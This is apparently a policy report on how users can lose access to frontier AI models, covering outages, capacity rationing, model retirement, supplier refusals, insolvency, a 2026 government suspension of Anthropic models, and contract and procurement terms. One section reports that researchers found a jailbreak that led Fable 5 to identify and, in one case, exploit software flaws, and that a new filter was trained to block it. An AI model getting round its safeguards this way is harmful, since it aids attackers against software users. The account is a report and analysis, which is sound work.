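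How much losing access to a model matters depends on what the model was used for. Researchers can still run statistical code that the model wrote, and mathematicians can still check a proof it helped produce. A paper on how often GPT-4 gives unsafe medical advice is harder to check once nobody can run GPT-4. Nobody can then find out whether the researchers made a mistake in their tests unless the researchers saved every prompt and answer, and even then a critic can't try a new prompt.

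Dependence may be most troublesome when a model serves as a measuring instrument. Suppose a team uses one to flag hospital notes that show signs of long-term lung damage. It flags 8% of notes in the first two years. Then the developer retires it, and its successor flags 11% in the third year. Lung damage may have become more common, or the new model may flag it more readily. The team can separate the two by running both models on the same thousand notes, but only while the old one is still available. If the old model flags 80 of them and the new one 110, the change of model accounts for the whole rise.

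Researchers can reduce the damage by recording the exact version, saving all outputs and having people label a sample by hand. Open weights solve most of the problem, since a team can store the model along with its data. The hospital that Yuksel describes could rerun a study on the same copy of Qwen3 ten years from now, if it kept the file and suitable machines. But the team then has to use a weaker model, and for some research questions only the strongest model is of interest. It is not known how many published results have already become unrepeatable in this way.

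Limited access causes a similar difficulty while the model still exists. A reviewer without approval to use Mythos cannot repeat an approved team's work, and a competing laboratory cannot try to improve on it with the same tool. This gives the approved laboratories an advantage unrelated to the quality of their ideas. Access can also end for everyone at once. In June 2026, a team in the middle of a long series of experiments with Mythos 5 would have had to stop or switch models, and either choice could have spoiled the comparison between its early and late results.

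### What a pandemic would require

A pandemic would make routine AI tools more valuable to hospitals, because more patients would arrive, some staff would be ill, and those who could write notes by hand would be needed most on the wards. Hospitals would mainly want their existing tools to keep working under a much heavier load. They would also want the tools to stay the same. A new version that summarises charts differently is usually just a nuisance, but it becomes a hazard when a nurse has 12 patients and no time to check.

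In an outbreak of a new disease, doctors would need the model to draw on current guidance and research as well as stay available. A model trained before the outbreak contains nothing about the disease and might confidently apply what it learned about an older one. ChatGPT for Healthcare can look up sources such as PubMed, an index of medical papers, and ClinicalTrials.gov, so those connections would also have to work. Hospitals would also have to agree on which early findings to trust, because no developer can settle that for them.

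Public health officials might notice the outbreak through the same record systems. Epic has introduced alerts that compare diagnosis rates by county and state and screen out seasonal patterns such as flu. The alerts depend on doctors recording diagnoses promptly. If a hospital relied on AI for its notes and codes and lost access in the first week, it might report cases late, when the count mattered most. This is speculative, but a health department could test it in an exercise.

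Laboratories would need permission to use a model more than they would need uninterrupted service. A laboratory studying a dangerous virus might need Mythos rather than Fable, and therefore Anthropic's approval. Developers have good reason to check applicants carefully, because the knowledge that helps someone make a vaccine can also help someone make a virus more dangerous. They can easily do those checks before an outbreak. A laboratory that applied only after the first deaths would lose days or weeks waiting for approval.

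It is less certain how much those weeks would matter. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine without a frontier model, within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, and US regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Trials and manufacturing took nearly all of the time in between. Better models might shorten trials by improving their design, or find drugs nobody would have thought to test. But if Codreanu and colleagues are right about where the bottleneck now is, a laboratory that lost access to its model early in a pandemic would usually still have more candidates than it could test.

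## How access to a model can be lost

If a laboratory loses access to a model in the first week of an outbreak, who can restore it depends on the cause. Engineers can repair a failed data centre, but they cannot overturn a government order or a decision by the developer's management.

| Cause of the cut-off | Who decides | Usual warning | What restores access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | Nobody, though the developer or its cloud company controls the repair | None | A repair, or spare machines elsewhere |
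| Shortage of capacity | The developer, which chooses whose use to limit | None to a few weeks | More chips or less demand |
| Retirement of a model | The developer | Weeks to a year | Loading the old weights again |
| Refusal to supply | The developer or the cloud company | Days, or none | A new agreement or another seller |
| Insolvency | Creditors, a court and any buyer | Often months of visible trouble | A buyer or a new lender |
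| Government order | Officials | None | A licence, a reversal or a court ruling |

### Technical failure

Uptime is the share of time a service works. At 99.5% uptime, a service is down for about 44 hours a year. The figures below are the companies' own. The winter figures come from OpenAI and the August figures from Anthropic (2026). The April figure appears in Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), which calls it substandard for business software.

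| Service | Period | Uptime | Time without service in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's APIs | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 53 minutes |
| ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 8 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to late April 2026 | 99.05% | 83 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.46% | 47 hours |
| Claude.ai | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.36% | 56 hours |
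| Claude for Government | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 100% | None |

OpenAI's availability figures probably make its service look more reliable than some customers find it, because they are averages across all models, subscription levels and types of error. The company warns that individual results may vary. Its API figure covers 12 components. If OpenAI weights them equally, a 12-hour failure of one component counts the same as a one-hour failure of the whole API.

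Averaging is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because user reports show a similar pattern. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* summarises data from the network-testing company Ookla, which counted 51 days of heavy disruption to AI services in the first quarter of 2026, up from 6 a year earlier. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, which the summary attributes to its rapid growth.

Anthropic logged incidents on 10 of the 15 days up to 26 August. In many of them, only some requests failed, so a program that retries automatically might have lost only seconds. In a more serious incident on 24 August, errors affected Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5 and other Claude models for nearly three hours. An older model from the same company, which was a good fallback for the developers in Hua's study, might not have helped that day. On 14 August, some customers could not reach Anthropic's status page for about three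 hours.

Outages often start in the systems that run a model rather than in the model itself. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into infrastructure failures, faulty model settings, faults in the software that runs the model, and operational failures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) identifies infrastructure as the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. A fault at Amazon's cloud on 20 October 2025 led to more than 315,000 reports of disruption in the United States, according to Ookla.

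On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but rarely hit all three services at once. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives each company's explanation. OpenAI had a routing error from about 7:43 a.m. Pacific Time and applied a fix at 8:17. Anthropic had an infrastructure problem that ended by 9:16. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours, and SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis.

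eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* puts the overlap at 93 minutes. That is exactly the time from the start of OpenAI's error to the end of Anthropic's, so the figure may be too high. OpenAI recorded a second period of errors later, but ChatGPT may have worked in between.

Even half an hour of overlap is a lot, because at the uptimes in the table, ChatGPT and the Claude API would be down together for less than three minutes a year if their failures were independent. One morning cannot prove that they aren't, since outages come in blocks and both services are busy during American working hours. The Claude and Grok outages may be linked, however, because Anthropic rents the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis from SpaceXAI, which apologised that day to its "impacted compute partners". No company has confirmed a common cause, and OpenAI's routing error may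 have been a coincidence.

### Shortage of capacity

A working service can still turn users away when demand is too high. In late March 2026, some of Claude's heaviest users were reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic had told subscribers that they would reach them faster at peak times.

Developers can also ration access through prices. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it expected demand to be very high and hard to predict. Customers who paid by the token got full access. Subscribers were to get the model for two weeks, then pay extra for it until the company had enough capacity.

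Anthropic later dropped part of this plan and, from 20 July, included Fable 5 in its Max and Team Premium subscriptions at half the usual limits. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) thinks competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol forced the change, and wonders whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to free up computing capacity.

In an emergency, a shortage of capacity for customers would partly reflect how a developer divides its chips between research and service. About half of OpenAI's computing went to research in 2025, so pausing that research could have roughly doubled its capacity to serve customers, if the same machines suited both kinds of work. Developers can do less about most other causes of lost access. But someone would have to decide which users came first, and a developer that rations by price favours a hedge fund over a rural clinic.

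### Retirement of a model

Developers retire old models mainly to free up hardware. An old model takes up almost as much memory with ten users as with ten thousand. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In November 2025 it also committed to keeping the weights of such models for as long as the company exists, so it should be able to bring a retired model back.

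In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the same day, without giving users advance notice. Paying users complained, and OpenAI restored their access within days. Businesses that used GPT-4o through the API kept access throughout. OpenAI finally withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

Users can prepare for a model's retirement, though Kim's study of late code changes suggests that many don't. If the retirement date fell during an emergency, the developer could postpone it, but this would keep some chips occupied. The developer wouldn't need to repair anything or get an outside body's agreement.

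### Refusal to supply

Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, lost most of its direct access to Anthropic's Claude models in June 2025. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. News reports had said OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partners.

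Windsurf still had some capacity from other hosts, and it let customers connect their own Anthropic accounts. OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf then fell through. Another AI company, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July, and Claude became available in the tool again.

Windsurf's customers had done nothing to cause the cut-off. A hospital could lose access in the same way if a competitor of Anthropic bought the company that supplies its note-taking software. A review of the hospital's own conduct, contracts and payments would not reveal this risk.

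A developer can also refuse to serve a company on security grounds because of who owns that company. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies that were more than half owned by Chinese groups, wherever those companies were based. A refusal for commercial or security reasons is easier to reverse than an outage, because the machines are still running and the developer could resume service within hours. However, the customer has no control over when the refusal ends.

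### Insolvency

No frontier developer has become insolvent. The closest recent case is Builder.ai, a Microsoft-backed London company that used AI to build apps for businesses. It began insolvency proceedings in May 2025, after a lender seized most of its cash. Customers risked losing apps and code they kept on its systems.

In the United States, a company that seeks protection under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code usually keeps operating while a court supervises its reorganisation. It can ask the court to let it abandon contracts that cost more than they bring in. If it abandons a licence to intellectual property, the code lets the customer keep using that property. This would help a customer who already has a copy of the model's weights. A customer with hosted access needs the company to keep running the model, and would be left with a claim for money if the company abandoned the contract.

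If a developer became insolvent, a sudden shutdown would be unlikely, because its models would be worth more to creditors if customers were still paying to use them. The creditors would probably look for a buyer and keep the profitable services running in the meantime. But computing bills would fall due even if no buyer had appeared, and anyone rescuing a developer with computing costs as high as Anthropic's would need a great deal of money quickly. A price rise or the closure of little-used services seems more likely than a complete stop.

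### The suspension of June 2026

A government order caused the best-documented cut-off of a frontier model. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Only members of Project Glasswing, a group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, got access to Mythos 5. Fable 5 was on general sale, but when one of its safety filters flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Opus 4.8 answered it.

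On 12 June 2026, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before giving either of two models to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatening criminal and civil penalties. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. They covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and also Britain, even though its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards.

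Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The company therefore shut off both models for everyone that evening. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, kept running, Kahn reported that night (*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

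Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, including their foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

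The Commerce Department removed the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

### Two accounts of the flaw

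The government and Anthropic agree that someone found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors and suppliers, had gotten the model to identify software flaws that attackers might exploit. The government and Anthropic disagree about how dangerous that was.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the government's case as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had shown that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. Officials then asked Anthropic to repair the safeguards or withdraw Fable 5, and the company refused. In his account, the export order was a last resort against a company that valued its product above safety.

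Anthropic first replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had seen only a narrow bypass, which had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. It complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and argued that the same standard would stop nearly every new model from any developer.

In a later account, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 had also, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. But it said that every model it tested could do the same, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. If so, attackers could still get that particular help from other models after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

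The government could still have had a reason to worry. Anthropic itself described the model behind Fable 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. A small hole in the safeguards might have been a sign of larger ones. In a brief test before the launch, Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a method that would defeat the safeguards broadly. Three days after the launch, nobody could be sure how much further an attacker might get. These concerns are a reasonable argument for a short pause while experts check the safeguards, but a weaker argument for a 19-day pause.

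Officials have told the public much less. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the analysis, he referred to CAISI, part of the department. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have tested both the original and the improved safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless CAISI changed its view or others in the government saw the risk differently.

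Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon was already in court with Anthropic, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, wrote on X that he could not tell whether the cause was a campaign against the company or extreme hawkishness. Others thought that Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Hostility to Anthropic is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

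Anthropic ended the dispute by training a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the Fable 5 that users got back was slightly less useful than before.

### Whether remote use is an export

Export controls are rules about what American companies may send abroad. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and in private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. An order covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. Kessler told the House committee that these letters, unlike licence applications,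 do not need review by the State, Defense and Energy departments.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The order also covered Canadians, which makes the regulation an odd basis for it.

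The order's weakest point is its assumption that a foreigner who uses a hosted model has received an export. A user in Toronto who sends a question to Fable 5 gets back only an answer, not the model's weights, which could plausibly count as controlled technology. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power.

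The rules also cover a "deemed export", in which a company releases technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that letting someone use a model is not a release either, because the user never sees its weights, design or source code. The department could reply that a foreign company might send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers (distillation). But the rules for deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

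Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. An answer that helps someone build a controlled cyber weapon might itself be controlled technology, and the user does receive the answer. This theory could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it is a weaker justification for banning all foreign use, even to translate a recipe, unless the safeguards are so poor that nothing narrower would work. Writing before Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter, Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible but the facts unclear. The letter restricted the models themselves, not particular answers.

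In a letter of 18 June, House members also asked the department about the legal basis for its action, which they said appeared to be a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June, Legion, a small company that makes software for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. The government lifted the controls a week later, before the court had publicly ruled.

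The order's doubtful legal basis gave users little protection. Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it ignored the order and the order proved valid, so it complied at once and negotiated. Even a customer with a strong case would normally need days or weeks to get a ruling, and a judge might hesitate to overrule a national security decision during a crisis.

### What users lost

Legion said it "instantaneously" lost the tool at the centre of its development, and called the harm "existential". It argued that AI moves too fast for a company to catch up once it falls behind, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion is American, but some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada.

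Legion made this claim in a legal filing, and it had to show serious harm to win an urgent ruling. It had had access to Fable 5 for only three days. Any competitor that relied on Fable 5 lost it at the same time, so Legion could have fallen behind only those that used something else. Hua's finding that programmers barely slowed down also makes the claim hard to accept. But that finding describes an average, and a small company in the middle of a difficult project might have done much worse.

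About 100 security professionals made a stronger argument on behalf of the public when they asked the government to reverse the order. They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) names Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and the chief executive of the security company Sophos among the professionals. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences. She warned that they had limited time to do this before attackers learned to use frontier models fully.

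Losing Fable 5 probably did little harm to security work, because its filters already passed many security requests to Opus 4.8, which stayed online. Losing Mythos 5 mattered more, but organisations that still had the earlier Mythos Preview would have had a good fallback, since Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as comparable to, or somewhat stronger than, the preview in most cases. Anthropic's statement that its other models were unaffected implies that the preview stayed available. The organisations that lost most may have been those waiting for their first access to Mythos, including those in allied countries, which were not on the list of 26 June.

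None of these accounts measures the damage. A useful study would compare the number of flaws the affected teams found and fixed in June with the numbers for the weeks before and after. The teams have the data, but they may not want to publish a list of weaknesses.

### Why a duty on the developer would not have helped

If Anthropic had promised 99.9% uptime for Fable 5, it would have been allowed about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. The suspension lasted 19 days. Customers might have been entitled to some money if the contract did not excuse failures caused by a government. But the promise could not have kept the model running, because Anthropic would have had to choose between breaking the contract and risking criminal penalties. A statutory duty to serve hospitals would have created the same conflict unless Congress had specified which law should prevail.

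A duty to keep models available could help with most causes of lost access other than a government order. A developer can reserve spare machines for an outage, postpone retiring a model, or keep supplying a customer whose new owner it dislikes. When the government orders the cut-off, users need limits on what officials may do. Congress could require reasons and a few days' notice, exempt hospitals and network defenders, or make an order expire unless a court confirms it. Each of these limits has a drawback if the danger is real. A few days' notice, for example, also gives attackers a few more days with the model.

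With better preparation, Anthropic could have cut off fewer users in the June suspension. If it had been able to check users' nationality, it could have kept serving Americans that weekend, although Legion's Canadian programmers and every foreign hospital would still have lost access. This would have required identity checks for a product that, by Anthropic's count, reached hundreds of millions of people. Mythos 5 was easier to restore first because it had few users and Anthropic already knew who they were.

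## What contracts, purchasing rules and voluntary commitments promise

A contract could require a developer to keep a model running through an outage, a shortage of chips or a commercial dispute, but it cannot overrule a government order. Standard terms for AI services rarely include such a requirement. At most, they usually promise a level of uptime and a reduced bill if the service falls below it.

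### Commercial terms

A service level agreement is the part of a contract that sets the uptime a provider promises. In 2025, Amazon promised 99.9% monthly uptime for Bedrock, the platform through which it sells Claude and other models, and Microsoft promised the same for OpenAI's models on Azure. OpenAI offered 99.9% to customers who bought capacity in advance. Anthropic supplied its service "as is" under its standard commercial terms, without an uptime promise, and gave customers who paid for priority only a target of 99.5%. Companies often revise these terms and negotiate separate ones with large customers, so a ministry or a big hospital group may have a better deal.

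A customer whose service misses the promised level can claim a service credit, a deduction from a later bill. For Bedrock in 2025, the credit was 10% of the month's charges if uptime fell below 99.9%, 25% if it fell below 99% and 100% if it fell below 95%. The table applies that scale to a hypothetical customer who pays $50,000 a month for a model, does work worth $100,000 a day with it and has no fallback.

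| Length of outage | Uptime in a 30-day month | Service credit | Value of work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99.86% | $5,000 | $4,200 |
| 12 hours | 98.3% | $12,500 | $50,000 |
| 3 days | 90% | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| 19 days | 36.7% | $50,000 | $1,900,000 |

The credit more than covers the loss from a one-hour outage. In a longer outage, the growing loss soon exceeds the credit, which is capped at the monthly bill.

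A service credit is compensation for a failure, agreed in advance. It doesn't oblige the company to end the failure or to supply the model from somewhere else. A cloud company short of machines could therefore give them to a customer who pays more and accept the cost of the credits. Amazon's agreement also made the credit the customer's only remedy for downtime. Even without such a limit, American courts normally award money for a broken contract. They order a company to perform it only when money would be inadequate, and a hospital in an emergency could hardly wait for that ruling.

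Customers receive no credit for many interruptions. Amazon's agreement excluded failures caused by events outside the company's reasonable control or by its suspension of a customer's account. Anthropic's 2025 terms let the company suspend service if it believed the law forbade it to continue, and end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. Under terms like these, a customer who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 would probably have had no claim.

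A longer notice period would not have helped either, because the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The firm adds that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect customers' citizenship and nationality, which might allow the company to keep serving Americans under a similar order.

Lawyers mostly advise customers to protect themselves. In *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*, Hengesbaugh recommends planning for models to become unavailable and considering redundancy across several models, though he admits this may be costly and inefficient. HSF Kramer suggests reviewing vendor contracts and contingency plans.

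A customer with enough money could ask for a contract that obliges the developer to keep a model available. The contract could name the machines that the developer must hold in reserve, set a deadline for restoring service on them and require both sides to practise switching to them. The developer would presumably charge for these machines, which would stand idle most of the year. Few hospitals could afford this alone, but the US government is a large enough buyer to negotiate it.

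### Permission to use a model

The Pentagon has concentrated on a different contract term. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services (Department of War, 2026). He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. The later dispute with Anthropic was about this demand.

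A contract clause that permits any lawful use of a model doesn't oblige the developer to keep the model running. Suppose an officer wants to use a hosted model to plan the evacuation of an embassy. The clause prevents the developer from objecting that its policy forbids military planning. But if the data centre loses power, the officer can't use the model, and the developer hasn't broken the clause because it hasn't prohibited anything. To make the developer responsible for the outage, the contract would need a separate term on uptime, backup machines or restoration.

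The unclassified memorandum contains no such term. It does set a deadline of 30 days after a new model's public release, by which the Pentagon should be able to deploy it, and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. A department that installs new models every few months would get a lot of practice at switching, which could shorten the delay before a fallback works, but it would also have less time to discover which tasks a new model refuses or gets wrong.

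The memorandum's rule on replaceable parts would probably help more in an emergency. Program managers must buy AI systems whose interfaces and documentation let another company connect its own product without the main contractor's help. This should make changing suppliers cheaper, but the change won't be fast unless the second model already has security approval and staff have tried it, as the late code changes in Kim's study suggest.

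Hegseth also ordered a budget review of military exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI. This gives commanders a reason to rehearse with a model, but the memorandum does not require them to rehearse without one. Switching the model off halfway through an exercise would test the fallback and still satisfy the order. The memorandum's classified annex on special initiatives might cover rehearsing without a model, although nothing in the unclassified text suggests that it does.

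### A ban on disabling models

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, comes closer to an availability rule. It covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security work. They must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that their people depend on for missions.

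The memorandum binds agencies rather than companies, so a developer has a duty only if it signs a contract that contains one. A contract can forbid a developer to switch off a hosted model, but the developer would still be able to do so. To remove that ability, the agency would need a copy of the model on machines that the government controls.

A developer could also obey the rule and still leave the agency with an ageing model, because declining to supply the next version arguably does not disable the one already installed. The D.C. Circuit later treated control over future versions as a risk in itself, but the memorandum refers to systems that people already depend on. It also sets no deadline for restoring service after an accident. Agencies must test for "availability" along with reliability and other qualities. Those tests could reveal a weak backup but would not oblige a developer to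 improve it.

Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for operational needs and other critical uses, but must report each exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, calls contract termination the backstop for the ban on disabling models. His essay is one of two in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Termination may deter a company that wants to keep its government customers, but it doesn't restore a model the company has already withdrawn. The one-year exceptions suggest that the White House expected some agencies to need a supplier they were supposed to drop. In the other essay, Michael Horowitz,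 a former Pentagon official, asks how the country gains by losing the technology and talent of a leading AI company.

The second protection Nguyen identifies is the memorandum's instruction to bring in several competing suppliers, which gave agencies 120 days to change their purchasing procedures. By then the Pentagon had made agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Having eight suppliers protects the Pentagon from one company's refusal better than any contract clause could, provided that more than one of their models can do the work and that they don't all run on the same cloud. The terms of the agreements do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether any requires a company to restore service during a war.

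The memorandum's opening section promises national security staff tools that will be "available when they matter most" and a supply chain that no one can sever in a conflict. No other published US document on buying AI appears to come closer to an emergency commitment. But this passage only states the administration's aims and gives no agency a task. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" to include recovery from technical malfunctions and attacks, but its instructions never use the term. The missing instructions may be in a classified annex, which was due by early September.

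The ban also has a large gap because it applies to companies and adversaries but not to the government itself. One week after Trump signed the memorandum, the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5. Federal agencies were among the organisations that needed permission to get the model back on 26 June.

### Civilian purchasing rules

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the US government, has been writing a standard clause for AI contracts. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it circulated a first draft in January 2026, a second in March and a formal proposal on 17 June. In these drafts, the government tried to extend its rights over models but did not ask for a guarantee of service.

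The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an "irrevocable" licence to use an AI system for any lawful purpose during the contract. The system could not have refused requests because of the company's own policies, though the company would not have had to retrain the model. The company would have kept ownership of the underlying model, and nothing in the draft required it to hand over the weights. If the company's servers had stopped, the agency would still have had its licence but could not have run the model.

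The draft also had rules against lock-in, which is dependence on a supplier because leaving would be too expensive. It required companies to use open formats and standard programming interfaces, and it required that agencies be able to export their data in a form another system could read. An agency that switched suppliers could therefore have taken its documents and past conversations with it, but it would still have had to rewrite instructions that worked well only with the old model and test the new model on its own tasks.

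When a supplier adapted a model for an agency, the draft gave the government ownership of the adaptations but left the original model with the company. The agency might therefore have owned an improvement it could not use anywhere else. The company also had to delete the adaptations from its systems at the end of the contract unless the government instructed otherwise, so an agency that forgot to give that instruction could have lost months of work.

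The draft's rule on retiring models was surprisingly mild. It required a company to make a "reasonable effort" to let the agency use the old model and its successor side by side for 30 days, or 15 days for a minor version. Anthropic already gives its ordinary customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, though it does not promise them a successor to test during that time. The draft contained no uptime figure, no deadline for restoring service and no rule for emergencies.

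The June proposal narrowed the government's rights after companies objected. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the licence would now cover only the work described in the contract. The proposal expressly exempted companies from disclosing model weights. The government would also have to give a supplier written notice and a chance to correct its mistakes before terminating the contract for a breach of the rules on unbiased AI and charging the supplier for removing the system.

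Some of the June changes would help an agency prepare for a cut-off. The proposal distinguished the company that trains a model from the companies that host it, adapt it and deliver the final product. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) reports that the main contractor would have to disclose every language model it used and the companies in each role, within 120 days of starting work unless the contract set another date. An agency with those lists could check whether five products all relied on one developer. In March 2026, by contrast, the health department asked its staff to identify where they depended on Anthropic after Trump had already ordered them to stop using its models.

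The lists would still be incomplete, because the proposal exempted models built into common commercial products, such as word processors, and models "incidental" to the main purchase. Venable points out that the clause did not define "incidental". A public hospital that bought a record system might argue that its note-writing model was incidental, even if doctors relied on it. Dependence is hardest to notice in products like these, so a narrower exemption would be more useful for emergency planning.

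The proposal also required 30 days' notice of planned material changes and a report within 72 hours of discovering an incident that affected government data. Both deadlines are reasonable for routine administration, but during a cyberattack a hospital or an agency would need to know within minutes that its model had stopped. The incident rule also covered data rather than lost service.

GSA issued the clause on 1 October as a deviation, which lets officials use it before the formal rulemaking is complete (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October and includes some changes industry groups had asked for (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Neither Venable's nor Crowell & Moring's account of the June proposal mentions a duty to keep a model running, and companies were unlikely to ask for one. An agency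 that wants such a duty can negotiate it in its own contract.

### Early access and approval lists

Outside its contracts, the US government has relied on voluntary arrangements. The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides for a framework under which developers can give the government early access to "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. A participating developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, and works with officials to choose those partners.

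Early access gives officials time to test a model and strengthen their own networks against it. It does not oblige the developer to keep the model available after release or to give the government more computing capacity in a crisis. The 30 days are counted back from a planned release date. A developer that intends to keep its strongest model for internal use has no such date, so the order does not clearly cover the models that Anthropic and OpenAI are holding back.

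The order also instructs the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to make it easier for states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". This could matter a great deal to a small hospital that cannot afford Mythos or would not know how to apply for it. But the order does not require any developer to sell to the hospital. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order also provides no new money.

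The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence for releasing a model. HSF Kramer doubts that the framework is voluntary in practice, because companies that stay out risk sudden export controls. Anthropic had cooperated with officials before it released Fable 5 and still received an export-control order, so participation did not protect it or its customers.

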